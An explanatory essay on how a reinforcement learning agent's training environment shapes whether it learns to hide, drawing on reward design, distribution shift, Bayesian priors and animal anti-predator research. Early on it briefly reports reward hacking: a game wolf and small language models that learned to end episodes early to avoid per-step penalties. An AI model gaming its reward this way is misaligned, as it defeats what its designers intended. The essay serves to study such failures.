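# Would a Reinforcement Learning Agent Trained in One Hostile Environment Learn to Hide? How Training Experience Shapes Learned Strategies

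## The question, and the reinforcement learning it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program, called the agent, learns to act through trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. It learns only from the situations it encounters, so an agent that encountered only danger may act very differently from one that encountered danger occasionally.

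Suppose an agent trains for ten million rounds in one walled arena. It starts each round at an entrance, with a goal on the far side and obstacles in between that block the view. A single pursuer roams the arena and chases whatever it sees. An engineer then stops the training and puts the agent in an identical arena with no pursuer. The agent might walk straight to the goal, creep from obstacle to obstacle as before, or stay behind the first obstacle indefinitely. The outcome depends on what the training rewarded, what the agent tried during training, and how much the arena varied.

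### Agent, policy and reward

In the standard setup described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent receives an observation at each time step, updates an internal summary of what it has seen, and picks an action. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. In the arena, one policy would be to get behind the nearest obstacle if the pursuer has come into view in the last twenty steps, and otherwise to head for the goal. The environment is everything else, including the walls, the pursuer and the rule that determines rewards.

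A round, or episode, runs until the agent reaches a terminal state, after which it receives no more reward and a new episode begins. In the arena, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or is caught. After being caught, the agent starts again at the entrance, and only the changes that learning has made to its policy carry over.

The agent sees only what lies in its line of sight, a condition known as partial observation. Murphy gives the example of a rodent or robot in a maze. An empty view may mean that the pursuer is far away or that it is standing behind the next block, so a good policy must use memory, either of the last few observations or of a longer history that a recurrent neural network compresses. Partial observation also matters when the agent moves to the empty arena, because its first view there matches the first view of many training episodes, and for a while it can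 observe nothing that would distinguish the two arenas.

Suppose the rewards are +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for capture and 0 for every other step. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, used the same +1 and −1 in a simulated copy of an arena where live mice evaded a robot. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy, written π, to raise this quantity:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

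Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all chance events, such as the pursuer's random movements. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A two-step detour behind an obstacle therefore reduces the reward's value by about 0.02. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

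Discounting shrinks penalties too. With γ at 0.99, a capture 100 steps away counts only about 0.37 times as much as a capture now, so delaying capture has some value even if it is certain. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. On this reading, the agent acts as if it had about a hundred steps left on average, whatever the pursuer does.

### What the objective leaves out

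The formula has no term for survival. Capture lowers the total only through the penalty a designer attached to it and the later rewards it cuts off. Without the −1 penalty, a caught agent loses only its chance of the +1 for reaching the goal. If the agent instead received +1 for every step without capture, its whole task would be to stay alive, for a total of up to 100 at γ = 0.99, and a shelter the pursuer cannot enter would be the best place in the arena. If it received −1 for every step, with no reward at the goal and no penalty for capture, running into the pursuer would be as good a way to end the episode as reaching the goal.

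*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments for learning algorithms, illustrates this with an environment that has only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. With the same layout and exit, the best policy is to never leave if the reward is +1 per step, and to leave at once if it is −1.

A simple computer game about a wolf hunting sheep illustrated the same point for a large Chinese audience. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for each second that passed. A failed chase of more than ten seconds therefore lost it more points than hitting the rock. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf had learned to run into the rock and end its life. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*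 (2026) describes similar behavior in language models that learned to cross a small grid. They lost 1 point per step, and reaching either the goal or the surrounding water ended the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water, since drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering.

In both cases, self-destruction was only as far as learning had got, and better strategies were available. The wolf's designers trained it for longer, and it learned to catch sheep. In the grid, one training run of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached the goal and scored close to the maximum, though other runs of the same model did not.

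Learning often gets stuck in such a place for lack of exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Under a common rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the worse-looking action gets a 5 per cent chance at each step. That is enough for the agent to peek out from behind an obstacle but far too little for it to cross an arena. If the policy favours staying put at each of 15 steps, the chance that the agent moves at all 15 is about 3 in 10²⁰. Murphy describes remedies such as repeating a random action for several steps and giving the agent a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. In a hostile arena, though, exploring also means getting caught more often, and each capture lowers the agent's estimate of the open floor's value.

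### Two readings of "a single hostile environment"

The phrase "one hostile environment" can mean one fixed layout with one fixed threat, or many layouts that are all hostile. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for distinguishing the two. It describes each version of an environment by a context, a set of values that fixes everything about it for the length of an episode, including where the walls stand, how fast the pursuer runs, and whether there is a pursuer at all. Each training episode uses a context drawn from the training distribution, which specifies the possible contexts and how often each occurs. If a single context has probability 1, the agent trains in a singleton environment, even if the pursuer moves at random.

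Training on *many hostile layouts* varies the layout but always includes a danger. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used five-by-five grids that each had one goal cell and one lava cell, in positions that changed from grid to grid. A similar version of the arena would move the walls every episode but always include the pursuer.

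The two readings favour different policies. In the fixed arena, the agent can do very well by memorising a route, such as turning left at the first block, waiting eleven steps and then running. No such route works across thousands of arenas, so training favours responses to what the agent can see, such as keeping an obstacle between itself and the pursuer. Those responses should carry over better to a new layout. But they aren't guaranteed to work well in an arena without a pursuer, because on either reading the agent never trained in one. During training, an agent that always hides would earn the same reward as one that hides only when a pursuer may be near.

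A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. Even a small shift can hurt performance. In the lava world of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent learns to cross a lava lake on one fixed map, then is tested on a map where the bridge has moved by one cell. Kirk and colleagues report that policies trained in a single environment do badly on even slightly adjusted versions of it.

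Removing the pursuer is an unusual shift because it makes the world safer. An agent that follows its old route across the lava burns, but one that stays in its old shelter is unharmed and just earns no reward. The generalisation gap, a common measure that Kirk and colleagues define as the return in training minus the return in testing, can miss this failure completely. The gap is zero for an agent that stayed in its shelter in both arenas, and Kirk and colleagues warn that a zero gap need not mean good performance. The failure does show up in regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, which is 0.86 for the sheltering agent if the goal is 15 steps away in the empty arena.

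### Three questions

Whether the agent would "learn to hide" comes down to three questions with separate answers.

Whether hiding is the best policy in the training arena depends on the layout, the pursuer, the rewards and the discount factor. Given all of these, one could calculate the answer without training an agent.

Whether training would find that policy depends on the algorithm, the amount of exploration and the length of training. For 20,000 rounds, the wolf did not find a better policy than the rock, though one was available. The opposite error is just as possible. An agent caught often in its first episodes could settle into hiding where a bold run would have earned more reward.

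Whether the habit of hiding would persist after a distribution shift depends on whether the agent is still learning. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes shifts that occur after the policy is finished from shifts that occur during learning. For the second case, it reports experiments in a 30-by-30 grid, where one component of the environment changed at episode 250 and training continued. An agent that is still learning can unlearn hiding, provided it ventures out often enough to discover that nothing chases it any more.

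A finished policy's behaviour in a new case depends on how its earlier training extends to that case, which the training data alone may not determine. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls generalisation from only a few contexts impossible without sufficient structure and prior information. In the arena, two agents with equally good training records could therefore behave differently once the pursuer is gone. One might walk to the goal while the other stays put, because their networks or algorithms led them to learn different rules that fitted the same experience. Such a difference can be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training.

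### What counts as hiding

For all three questions, hiding means giving up reward or movement in order not to be found or reached. Biologists also include this loss in the optimal hiding time model, which *Sea anemones modify their hiding time based on their commensal damselfish* summarises as a balance between the risk of predation and what the animal loses by staying in a refuge. An animal that comes out too soon may meet the predator, but waiting too long takes time away from feeding.

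The words "in order not to" are harder to apply to a program, since we can't directly observe a purpose in a policy. It helps to compare the agent with a second one trained in the same arena without the pursuer from the start. If the second agent also sits behind the first obstacle, the pursuer does not explain why the first agent sits there.

Fleeing puts distance between an animal and a threat, which hiding need not do, but animals often combine the two. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, a review by Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019), shows that mice run to a shelter they remember even when the route leads towards the threat. Freezing is closer to hiding because its main function is to avoid detection, and animals tend to switch to it from escape when they know of no refuge within reach. But stillness counts as hiding only where it makes an agent harder to find. Freezing on the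 open floor does not hide an agent from a pursuer that notices anything in its line of sight, so the surroundings must also offer cover. *Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios* treats hiding as a separate response, and in its scenarios of psychological threat, people were more likely to choose hiding when a hiding place was available.

An agent that refuses to act can look like one that is hiding. Kenton and colleagues capped episodes at fifty steps and counted running out of time as an acceptable failure, unlike touching the lava. That rule is sensible for safety, but the timeout count includes both agents that were avoiding the lava and agents that were lost. Concealing information also differs from hiding in the sense used here. A language model may withhold a fact from its user without giving up reward or movement, so evidence that models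 conceal information is not evidence that they hide.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can establish the best policy for an arena whose rules are fully known, and the limits on what any learner could infer from it. Simulation can show what a particular algorithm learns and, by changing only the training arena, how the arena affects what it learns, but always with rewards and pursuers that a designer chose. Animal studies add real danger and real bodies, but Han and colleagues point out that mice have inherited caution from millions of years of evolution, which a newly initialised network lacks. Observing released systems can establish that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but can seldom show that a narrow training distribution caused it, because there is rarely a second system that differs only in its training.

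## When hiding is the best policy: a small model with numbers

A model with two actions can show when hiding is the best policy. At each step the agent either ventures out, which earns a reward of 1, or hides, which earns 0. Each step is dangerous with probability d, and the agent can see whether it is dangerous before choosing. If the agent ventures out in a dangerous step, it collects the reward, and then the pursuer catches it with probability 0.5, which ends the episode. Hiding is always safe, and so is venturing out in any other step. The discount factor is 0.9.

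### Boldness against caution

The agent loses nothing by venturing out in a safe step, so it only has to decide what to do in a dangerous one. An agent is bold if it always ventures out and cautious if it ventures out only in safe steps.

Let V be the value of a policy at the start of a step, before the agent has seen whether there is danger. The bold agent collects 1. It survives the step with probability 1 − 0.5d, after which it faces the same situation again, one step later and so at 0.9 of the value:

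V = 1 + 0.9(1 − 0.5d)V, which gives V = 1/(0.1 + 0.45d)

The cautious agent collects 1 only in safe steps, an average of 1 − d per step, but the pursuer never catches it:

V = (1 − d) + 0.9V, which gives V = (1 − d)/0.1

| Share of dangerous steps, d | Value of boldness | Value of caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.90 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.08 | 5.00 |
| 7/9 (about 0.78) | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
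| 1 | 1.82 | 0 |

Caution is better when half the steps are dangerous, but boldness is better when nine in ten are. The two values are equal when (1 − d)(1 + 4.5d) = 1, which holds at d = 0, where the policies are identical, and at d = 7/9.

A single dangerous step shows why the preference reverses. By venturing out, the agent gains 1 but has a one-in-two chance of losing its future, which is worth 0.9V. The expected loss is 0.45V, so hiding is better only if V exceeds 2.22. A cautious agent gains only on safe steps, so V falls as danger spreads, reaching 2.22 at d = 7/9. When every step is dangerous, hiding is worthless because the agent survives without ever reaching a safe step on which it could gain anything.

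### Penalties for capture and rewards for survival

So far, capture has only stopped the agent from earning future rewards. Suppose it also brings an immediate penalty L. Under constant danger, each venture then earns 1 − 0.5L on average, and a policy of always venturing out is worth (1 − 0.5L)/0.55. Hiding is still worth 0, so it is better only when L exceeds 2. With a penalty of 1, the same size as the reward, always venturing out is still worth 0.91.

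The threshold is 2 because the capture probability is one half. If the pursuer caught the agent in only one venture out of ten, L would have to exceed 10. Safe steps lower the threshold because they give the agent future rewards to lose by being caught. When nine steps in ten are dangerous (d = 0.9), caution is the better policy for any penalty above 1.1. When d is below 7/9, caution is better even without a penalty.

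A small reward for staying alive can have the same effect as a large penalty. Suppose the agent receives b at the end of every step it survives, whether it ventured out or hid. Under constant danger, hiding forever is worth 10b, while boldness is worth (1 + 0.5b)/0.55. Both are worth 2 at b = 0.2, so a designer who adds a bonus of 0.25 per step as mild encouragement makes permanent hiding the best policy. The bonus works like a penalty because a captured agent loses its future bonuses, which at b = 0.2 are worth 2, the same as the penalty threshold.

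Near these thresholds, a small difference in training can lead to a large difference later. If two agents train under constant danger, one with a penalty of 1.9 and the other with a penalty of 2.1, venturing out is worth 0.09 to the first and −0.09 to the second. The best policy is therefore to venture out for the first agent and to hide for the second. If the pursuer then disappears and each agent keeps its policy, the first earns 10, the most possible, and the second earns 0.

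### The discount factor

A higher discount factor γ gives future rewards more weight, which favours caution provided there are future rewards worth having. Caution is the better policy when d is below (3γ − 2)/γ. If γ is two thirds or less, caution is never better, however rare the danger. At γ = 0.99, it is better as long as fewer than about 98 per cent of steps are dangerous.

| Discount factor | Caution is best if d is below | Survival reward that makes hiding best under constant danger | Capture penalty that makes hiding best under constant danger |
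|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | above 0.40 | above 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | above 0.20 | above 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | above 0.10 | above 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | above 0.02 | above 2 |

The penalty threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, because the reward and the penalty arrive in the same step and discounting shrinks neither. Without a penalty or a survival reward, raising γ doesn't favor hiding under constant danger either, since hiding is worth 0 at any γ below 1. But a survival reward accumulates for as long as the agent lives, so the reward per step needed to make hiding best is 2(1 − γ), which is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99. With a survival reward of 0.05, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore switches the best policy from venturing out to hiding.

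### Animals that must eat

Biologists had already made a similar argument about animals. Lima and Bednekoff (1999), in *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, proposed the risk allocation hypothesis, which concerns how an animal divides feeding and defence between more and less dangerous periods. They concluded that an animal should defend itself most strongly in dangerous periods that are brief and rare. As those periods become longer or more frequent, the animal has to feed during them too to get enough food. It may also defend itself little in the safer periods, because it feeds as much as it can then.

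Van Buskirk, Müller and colleagues (2002), in *A test of the risk allocation hypothesis*, write that the argument assumes the animal has a fixed time in which to get enough food, that defending itself reduces how much food it gets, and that it can judge the present danger and remember how danger has changed. For example, an animal might need to feed for six hours in a ten-hour day. If two of the hours are dangerous, it can hide through both. If eight are dangerous, it must feed for at least four hours in danger, however frightening the predator is.

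Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto (2010), in *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior*, compare two animals that each defend a territory, one where birds of prey are overhead for most of the day and one where they rarely appear. If the first animal took cover every time, it would fail to eat or find a mate, so it may hide only briefly or let a predator come closer before it flees. The second can stay in the bushes for a long time when a raptor does appear. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto conclude that animals in places with many predators should be less wary of an approaching one. Ferrari, Sih and Chivers (2009), in *The paradox of risk allocation*, call this a paradox and found only mixed support for it in experiments.

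The small model reproduces several of these predictions. It favours caution when the predator is deadlier, but boldness once the predator appears often enough. If capture in a dangerous step were certain, the break-even share would rise from 7/9 to 8/9. The model also has a threshold, since the best response to a dangerous step stays the same as d rises from near 0 to 7/9 and then reverses. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto suggest that a similar threshold may explain why some experiments found no effect. A small increase in the frequency of danger may change nothing while the animal still has long safe periods to eat.

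The length of dangerous periods matters as well as their share. Suppose that safe and dangerous spells alternate, and that every spell has the same chance r of ending at each step. Half of all steps are then dangerous. If each step were independently safe or dangerous with equal chance, hiding from danger would clearly be better. But an agent that hides through a dangerous spell has to wait for its next reward, so its position during the spell is worth only 5 − 0.5/(0.1 + 1.8r). Venturing out would gain it 1 but risk half of that value, so hiding is better only if the value exceeds 2, which requires r to be above 1/27. If spells last longer than 27 steps on average, the agent should venture out in danger even though half of all steps are safe.

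In the original hypothesis, Lima and Bednekoff's animal leaves hiding because it has to meet a food requirement. The agent in this model has no hunger and leaves to collect rewards, which all count the same. Luttbeg (2015), in *Re-examining the causes and meaning of the risk allocation hypothesis*, tested how much this difference matters by simulating prey under both kinds of payoff. The risk allocation pattern appeared both when fitness depended on reaching a food threshold and when it rose in proportion to food, but for different reasons.

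Luttbeg also let the prey's rules for weighing information evolve under different frequencies of danger, then tested the prey in other conditions. The frequency they had evolved under made little difference to how strongly they showed the pattern. Their behaviour depended on their current energy and how many feeding periods remained, not on their expectations about future danger. This is hopeful for whether hiding can be undone, because prey whose rule responds to hunger and time can behave differently in a new world without learning anything new. The agent in the small model has neither cue, so its best choice depends only on what it can expect from the future.

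Real animals also have to act on uncertain signs of danger. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) criticised the standard model for treating each alarm as an isolated decision. Their model includes the animal's energy reserves and future decisions. As Masterson reports in *Live fast and die young*, this model predicts that prey become less likely to flee as predators become more common. An animal can make up for an occasional missed meal, but it would starve if alarms were constant and it fled from every one.

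Lima and Bednekoff also warned that a common experimental procedure probably overstates how much animals hide when danger is chronic. The procedure keeps animals in safety and then exposes them to a short burst of danger, which is when they lose the least by hiding.

### The economics of fleeing

Risk allocation concerns how an animal spreads its defences over time. Ydenberg and Dill's *The economics of fleeing from predators* (1986) deals with a single encounter, in which a feeding animal sees a predator approach and must decide when to flee. If it flees, it loses food, and if it stays, it risks capture. While the predator is far away, the animal would lose more by fleeing than by staying, so it does better to wait. It should flee at the distance where the two losses are equal. Dill and Ydenberg restate this rule in *The group size* (1987).

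The small model contains the same balance. If the chance of capture in a step depends on how near the pursuer is, the agent should take cover once that chance, multiplied by the value of its future, exceeds the reward it would give up. When that reward is 1, an agent whose V is 5 should leave once the chance of capture passes 22 per cent, and an agent whose V is 2 should stay until it passes 56 per cent. If the reward is 2, both limits double, so the agent whose V is 2 should never leave because its limit is above 100 per cent.

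The original 1986 model left out how much the animal has to lose. Cooper, Samia and Blumstein (2015), in *FEAR, Spontaneity, and Artifact in Economic Escape Theory*, describe a later model by Cooper and Frederick that includes it. This model adds what the animal gains by staying to its expected fitness at the start of the encounter, then multiplies the total by its chance of survival if it flees at a given distance. The animal flees at the distance where the result is highest. Once the 1986 model also includes the animal's fitness, both models give the same prediction about whether a given change should make the animal flee earlier or later.

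Cooper and colleagues count hundreds of studies that support the economic view. Animals flee sooner from a fast or direct approach, and they let a predator come closer when fleeing would mean leaving food or a social opportunity. Fewer studies have examined what animals lose by fleeing than have examined risk, and in most of them the predator was a person walking towards the animal. The 1986 model also did not account for the fact that many animals flee at a greater distance when the approach begins further away. One proposed explanation is that watching a predator takes attention away from feeding, so staying becomes less rewarding the longer the approach lasts.

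Being in a group can also make it worthwhile to stay in the open. Dill and Ydenberg let newly hatched water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds, feed on a dead fly in groups of one to five while a cannibalistic adult approached. Pairs fled at the greatest distance, and the distance fell as group size rose from two to five. Dill and Ydenberg suggest that each insect in a larger group is less likely to be the victim, whereas a lone insect often notices the adult too late to flee as early as it should. In most approaches the insects did not flee at all, which the researchers could not fully explain. In the small model, if the pursuer took at most one of five agents and chose it at random, each agent's chance of capture would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Under constant danger, the penalty needed to make hiding best would then rise from 2 to 10.

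### What the model takes for granted

The agent in the model can always see whether a step is dangerous. If it could not, it would have to treat every step alike, and at d = 0.5 its best policy would have a value of 3.08 instead of 5. Seeing the danger therefore adds 1.92. Above d = 7/9, seeing the danger adds nothing, because the agent ventures out whether or not the step is dangerous.

Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues*, studied imperfect information in a richer model, where danger changes from time to time over 20 steps and prey can choose any level of feeding effort. In the main version, prey that die lose all the food they have gathered, so they have more to lose as they gather more. The prey did better when they paid more attention to cues that are precise when danger is low, such as other animals singing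 or feeding, than to cues that are precise when danger is high, such as the sight of a predator. Their behaviour varied little at high levels of danger, so knowing the exact level helped them little. The risk allocation hypothesis also relies on good information. In Luttbeg's simulations, the pattern it predicts weakened but often survived when information was unreliable, while Beauchamp and Ruxton (2011), in *A reassessment of the predation risk allocation hypothesis*, argue that limited cognition may keep animals from responding optimally. Meuthen (2025), in *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, suggests that some of the conflicting results in snails arose because the animals could not be certain how dangerous their surroundings were.

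The model's refuge is also perfect, meaning the pursuer never finds a hiding agent. Suppose instead that under constant danger the pursuer finds a hiding agent in one step out of ten. The agent will probably receive the penalty eventually even if it hides, so it has less reason to give up rewards in the meantime. The penalty needed to make hiding the better policy rises from 2 to 4.75, so an imperfect refuge can make an agent less likely to hide.

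Finally, the agent in the model has nothing to learn, since the calculation uses the true capture probability. A learning agent has to estimate the value of venturing out from its own experience, which is hard near a threshold. With a penalty of 1.9 under constant danger, each venture brings either +1 or −0.9, and the average is only +0.05. The agent would need about 1,400 ventures before we could expect its average to be two standard errors above zero.

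## What an agent can learn from one environment

A learning agent isn't given the true odds of capture and has to learn from the episodes it has experienced. Several rules may fit those episodes equally well, so an agent with a perfect training record may have learned a different rule from the one its designer intended. The episodes also affect how much evidence the agent needs before it treats a new world as safe. If its first few ventures go badly, it may never collect the experience that would show that venturing out is the better strategy.

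### Different rules, same reward

Suppose hiding is the best policy in the fixed arena and the only good shelter is in the north-east corner. An agent that goes to this corner in every episode might have learned to hide from pursuers, to hide from anything that moves, or just to go to the north-east corner. All three rules produce the same movements in training and earn the same reward. The learning algorithm favours one policy over another only when their rewards differ, so another ten million episodes in the same arena would not separate the three rules, although small changes to the arena would.

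| What the agent learned | Pursuer present, shelter moved | Harmless cart in place of the pursuer | Nothing else in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide from pursuers | Goes to the new shelter | Walks to the goal | Walks to the goal |
| Hide from anything that moves | Goes to the new shelter | Hides | Walks to the goal |
| Go to the north-east corner | Stands exposed in the old corner | Stays in the corner | Stays in the corner |

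Reward does not distinguish between these rules, so which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as the network's design and the random numbers it started from. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a number puzzle. Most people would continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5 because they expect simple patterns, but the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 produces the same four numbers and then 29. A network's design also makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and going to a fixed corner may well be easier to learn than telling a pursuer from a cart.

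In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained agents to name the piece of clothing in a picture. An agent lost 1 point for each wrong answer and tried again with the same picture, and a right answer ended the episode. They compared a standard agent with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the standard agent did worst on new ones. Training had not taught it what to do after a mistake, so when its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step.

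### Memorising a level

An agent that always meets the same layout can also do well by memorising what to do there. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a version of the video game Zelda, where the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door without being killed by enemies. After 60 million steps on a single level, the agents averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on it. On four other levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and did worse than an agent that acted at random on three of them. Agents trained on four levels did well on all of them but averaged only 1.91 on a fifth.

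Justesen and colleagues concluded that such agents memorise sequences of actions. The scores don't show whether the agents hid, and the agents could also defend themselves with a sword. But the experiment does show that an agent can train for a long time among enemies without learning a general way to deal with them.

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested memorisation more directly by giving agents arbitrary rewards, with no underlying logic to understand. It divided the reward function into bins and multiplied some or all of them by random numbers between −1 and 1. Agents trained on a single version of the environment still learned to collect these rewards.

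Training on more levels helps, but sometimes slowly. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on 20,000 random mazes still scored considerably lower on test mazes than on the training ones. The problem remains with current methods. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a standard learning algorithm did much worse when the physics of simulated control tasks changed between training and testing.

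Usaratniwart and colleagues then adjusted the training reward to raise the agent's score in a separate set of environments. The agent never trained in those environments, and the adjustment used only its total scores there. The resulting policies did about as well in unseen conditions as in training. Even just a total score from another environment can therefore help distinguish between policies that perform equally well in the training environment.

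### Not knowing which world this is

Ghosh and colleagues also explain why the best policy in training can be the wrong one in a new environment. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map is the best policy there. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it would do so more than 5 per cent of the time, looking through the windows is better.

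The map always contains the answer, but after training in only a few zoos, the agent can't reliably find it. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as partial observation. The training episodes are consistent with many possible worlds, each with some probability. A test episode takes place in one of these worlds, and the agent can't tell which. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" refers to knowledge, and a POMDP is a decision problem with partial observation. They prove that a policy's average reward in this problem equals its expected reward at test time if the probabilities assigned to the worlds before training were correct.

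The best policy under such uncertainty may include actions that would not be best in any of the possible worlds. Suppose that leaving the shelter earns a reward of +1 in a safe arena and −1 in a hostile one, and that staying earns 0. The agent can also peek out first, which reduces its reward by 0.1 but reveals which arena it is in. An agent that already knew would never peek. If the agent knows only that the arena is hostile with probability h, its expected reward is 0 for staying, 1 − 2h for leaving and 0.9 − h for peeking, so peeking is best whenever h is between 0.1 and 0.9. Training only in hostile arenas would eliminate peeking, because the agent would lose 0.1 each time and always go back to hiding.

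An agent with memory can use what it has already tried in the episode. Suppose the goal is behind the left door with probability 0.9 and otherwise behind the right one. An agent with memory tries the left door and then the right, making an average of 0.1 wrong attempts. If it has no memory and always picks the left door, it will fail in one episode out of ten, however many times it tries. Ghosh and colleagues derive that, in such cases, an agent without memory should choose each option in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is correct. It would then pick the left door three times in four and make 0.6 wrong attempts on average. Similarly, an agent that can't remember how long the arena has been quiet may do best to step out at random now and then. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be, so adding the same noise everywhere can still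 fail badly.

To test these ideas, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 game levels and penalised each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. On new levels, the combined policy clearly beat a standard agent in three of four games. When they cut the number of training levels in a maze game to 50, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started with.

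The test levels in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training levels. If every training arena has a pursuer, an arena without one falls outside that distribution. Training provides no evidence about how likely such an arena is, so the probability the agent should assign to it depends entirely on its assumptions before training.

### Training frequencies as prior beliefs

If safe worlds do appear in training, their frequency affects which policy works best. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent with memory that meets a randomly chosen task in each episode and can't see which one it is. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest possible average reward for that mix of tasks. Such a policy weighs each task by how often it occurred in training and how well it explains what the agent has observed so far in the episode. This amounts to Bayes' rule, the standard formula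 for updating beliefs on evidence, with the training frequencies as the prior beliefs.

An agent can learn to apply Bayes' rule without anyone programming it in. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. If every bias is equally common, the right prediction after two heads and one tail is a 60 per cent chance of heads. The network learned to track the numbers of heads and tails in its memory, much as a program written for the purpose would. During an episode, the network's memory changes but its weights stay fixed, so an agent of this kind can adapt to a new world after its training has ended.

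In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, all simple enough that they could calculate the best policy. In the gambling tasks, the agent repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs, so it had to weigh trying the less familiar one against taking the one that looked better. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues caution that this result requires a network that can represent the best policy and training that finds it, which may not happen in more complex tasks.

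Suppose the agent hears birdsong in 80 per cent of steps in a safe world but only 20 per cent in a hostile one. Birdsong is four times as likely in a safe world, so each step with birdsong divides the odds that the world is hostile by four. If the agent cannot peek and the payoffs are those used for peeking, leaving the shelter is worthwhile once the world is more likely safe than hostile.

If 90 per cent of training worlds were hostile, the odds of hostility start at 9 to 1. One song lowers them to 2.25 to 1, which is not enough, and a second lowers them to 0.56 to 1, or a 36 per cent chance.

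| Hostile share of training worlds | Chance of hostility after two songs | Chance after four songs | Songs needed before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 3% | 2 |
| 99% | 86% | 28% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 80% | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

Making safe worlds rarer in training only slightly increases the number of songs the agent needs. Even if just one training world in a million were safe, ten songs would be enough. But if training includes no safe worlds, no number of songs is enough, because a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A designer who wants an agent to recover from hostile training may therefore gain a great deal from including a few safe worlds, provided the agent learns to use them.

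The calculation assumes a run of songs with no silent steps between them. In this example a silent step is four times as likely in a hostile world, so each silence cancels one song. The agent would do better to wait longer than the simple rule requires. With 90 per cent hostile worlds, leaving after two songs has an expected value of 0.28. If the agent waits until songs outnumber silences by three, the expected value rises to 0.55 before discounting, because most agents in hostile worlds never reach that point.

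When all training worlds are hostile, a real network may not follow Bayes' rule for every input. Four songs in a row occur by chance about once in 625 runs of four steps, so over ten million episodes the agent would hear them many times, find the pursuer still there, and learn to stay hidden. Ten in a row occur about once in ten million runs of ten steps, so the agent would get little training in how to respond to them. It might then do anything, and Ortega and colleagues point out that behaviour in such cases depends on how the network generalises.

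A single environment can still vary. If the pursuer in the fixed arena sometimes leaves for fifty steps, an agent with memory could learn that a long quiet spell means it is safe to venture out, and might then walk to the goal in an empty arena. Ortega and colleagues describe how an agent can learn to make such inferences from a single environment that passes through different states. They warn that designers cannot easily control what the agent learns this way.

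### Prey facing uncertain threats

Prey face a similar problem when they see a movement and can't tell whether it is a predator. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2011), in *How should prey animals respond to uncertain threats?*, modelled an animal that combines the evidence into a single score and flees if the score passes a threshold. Predators tend to produce higher scores than harmless objects, but the ranges overlap. A low threshold makes the animal waste time and mating opportunities by fleeing harmless objects, while a high one makes it ignore some predators.

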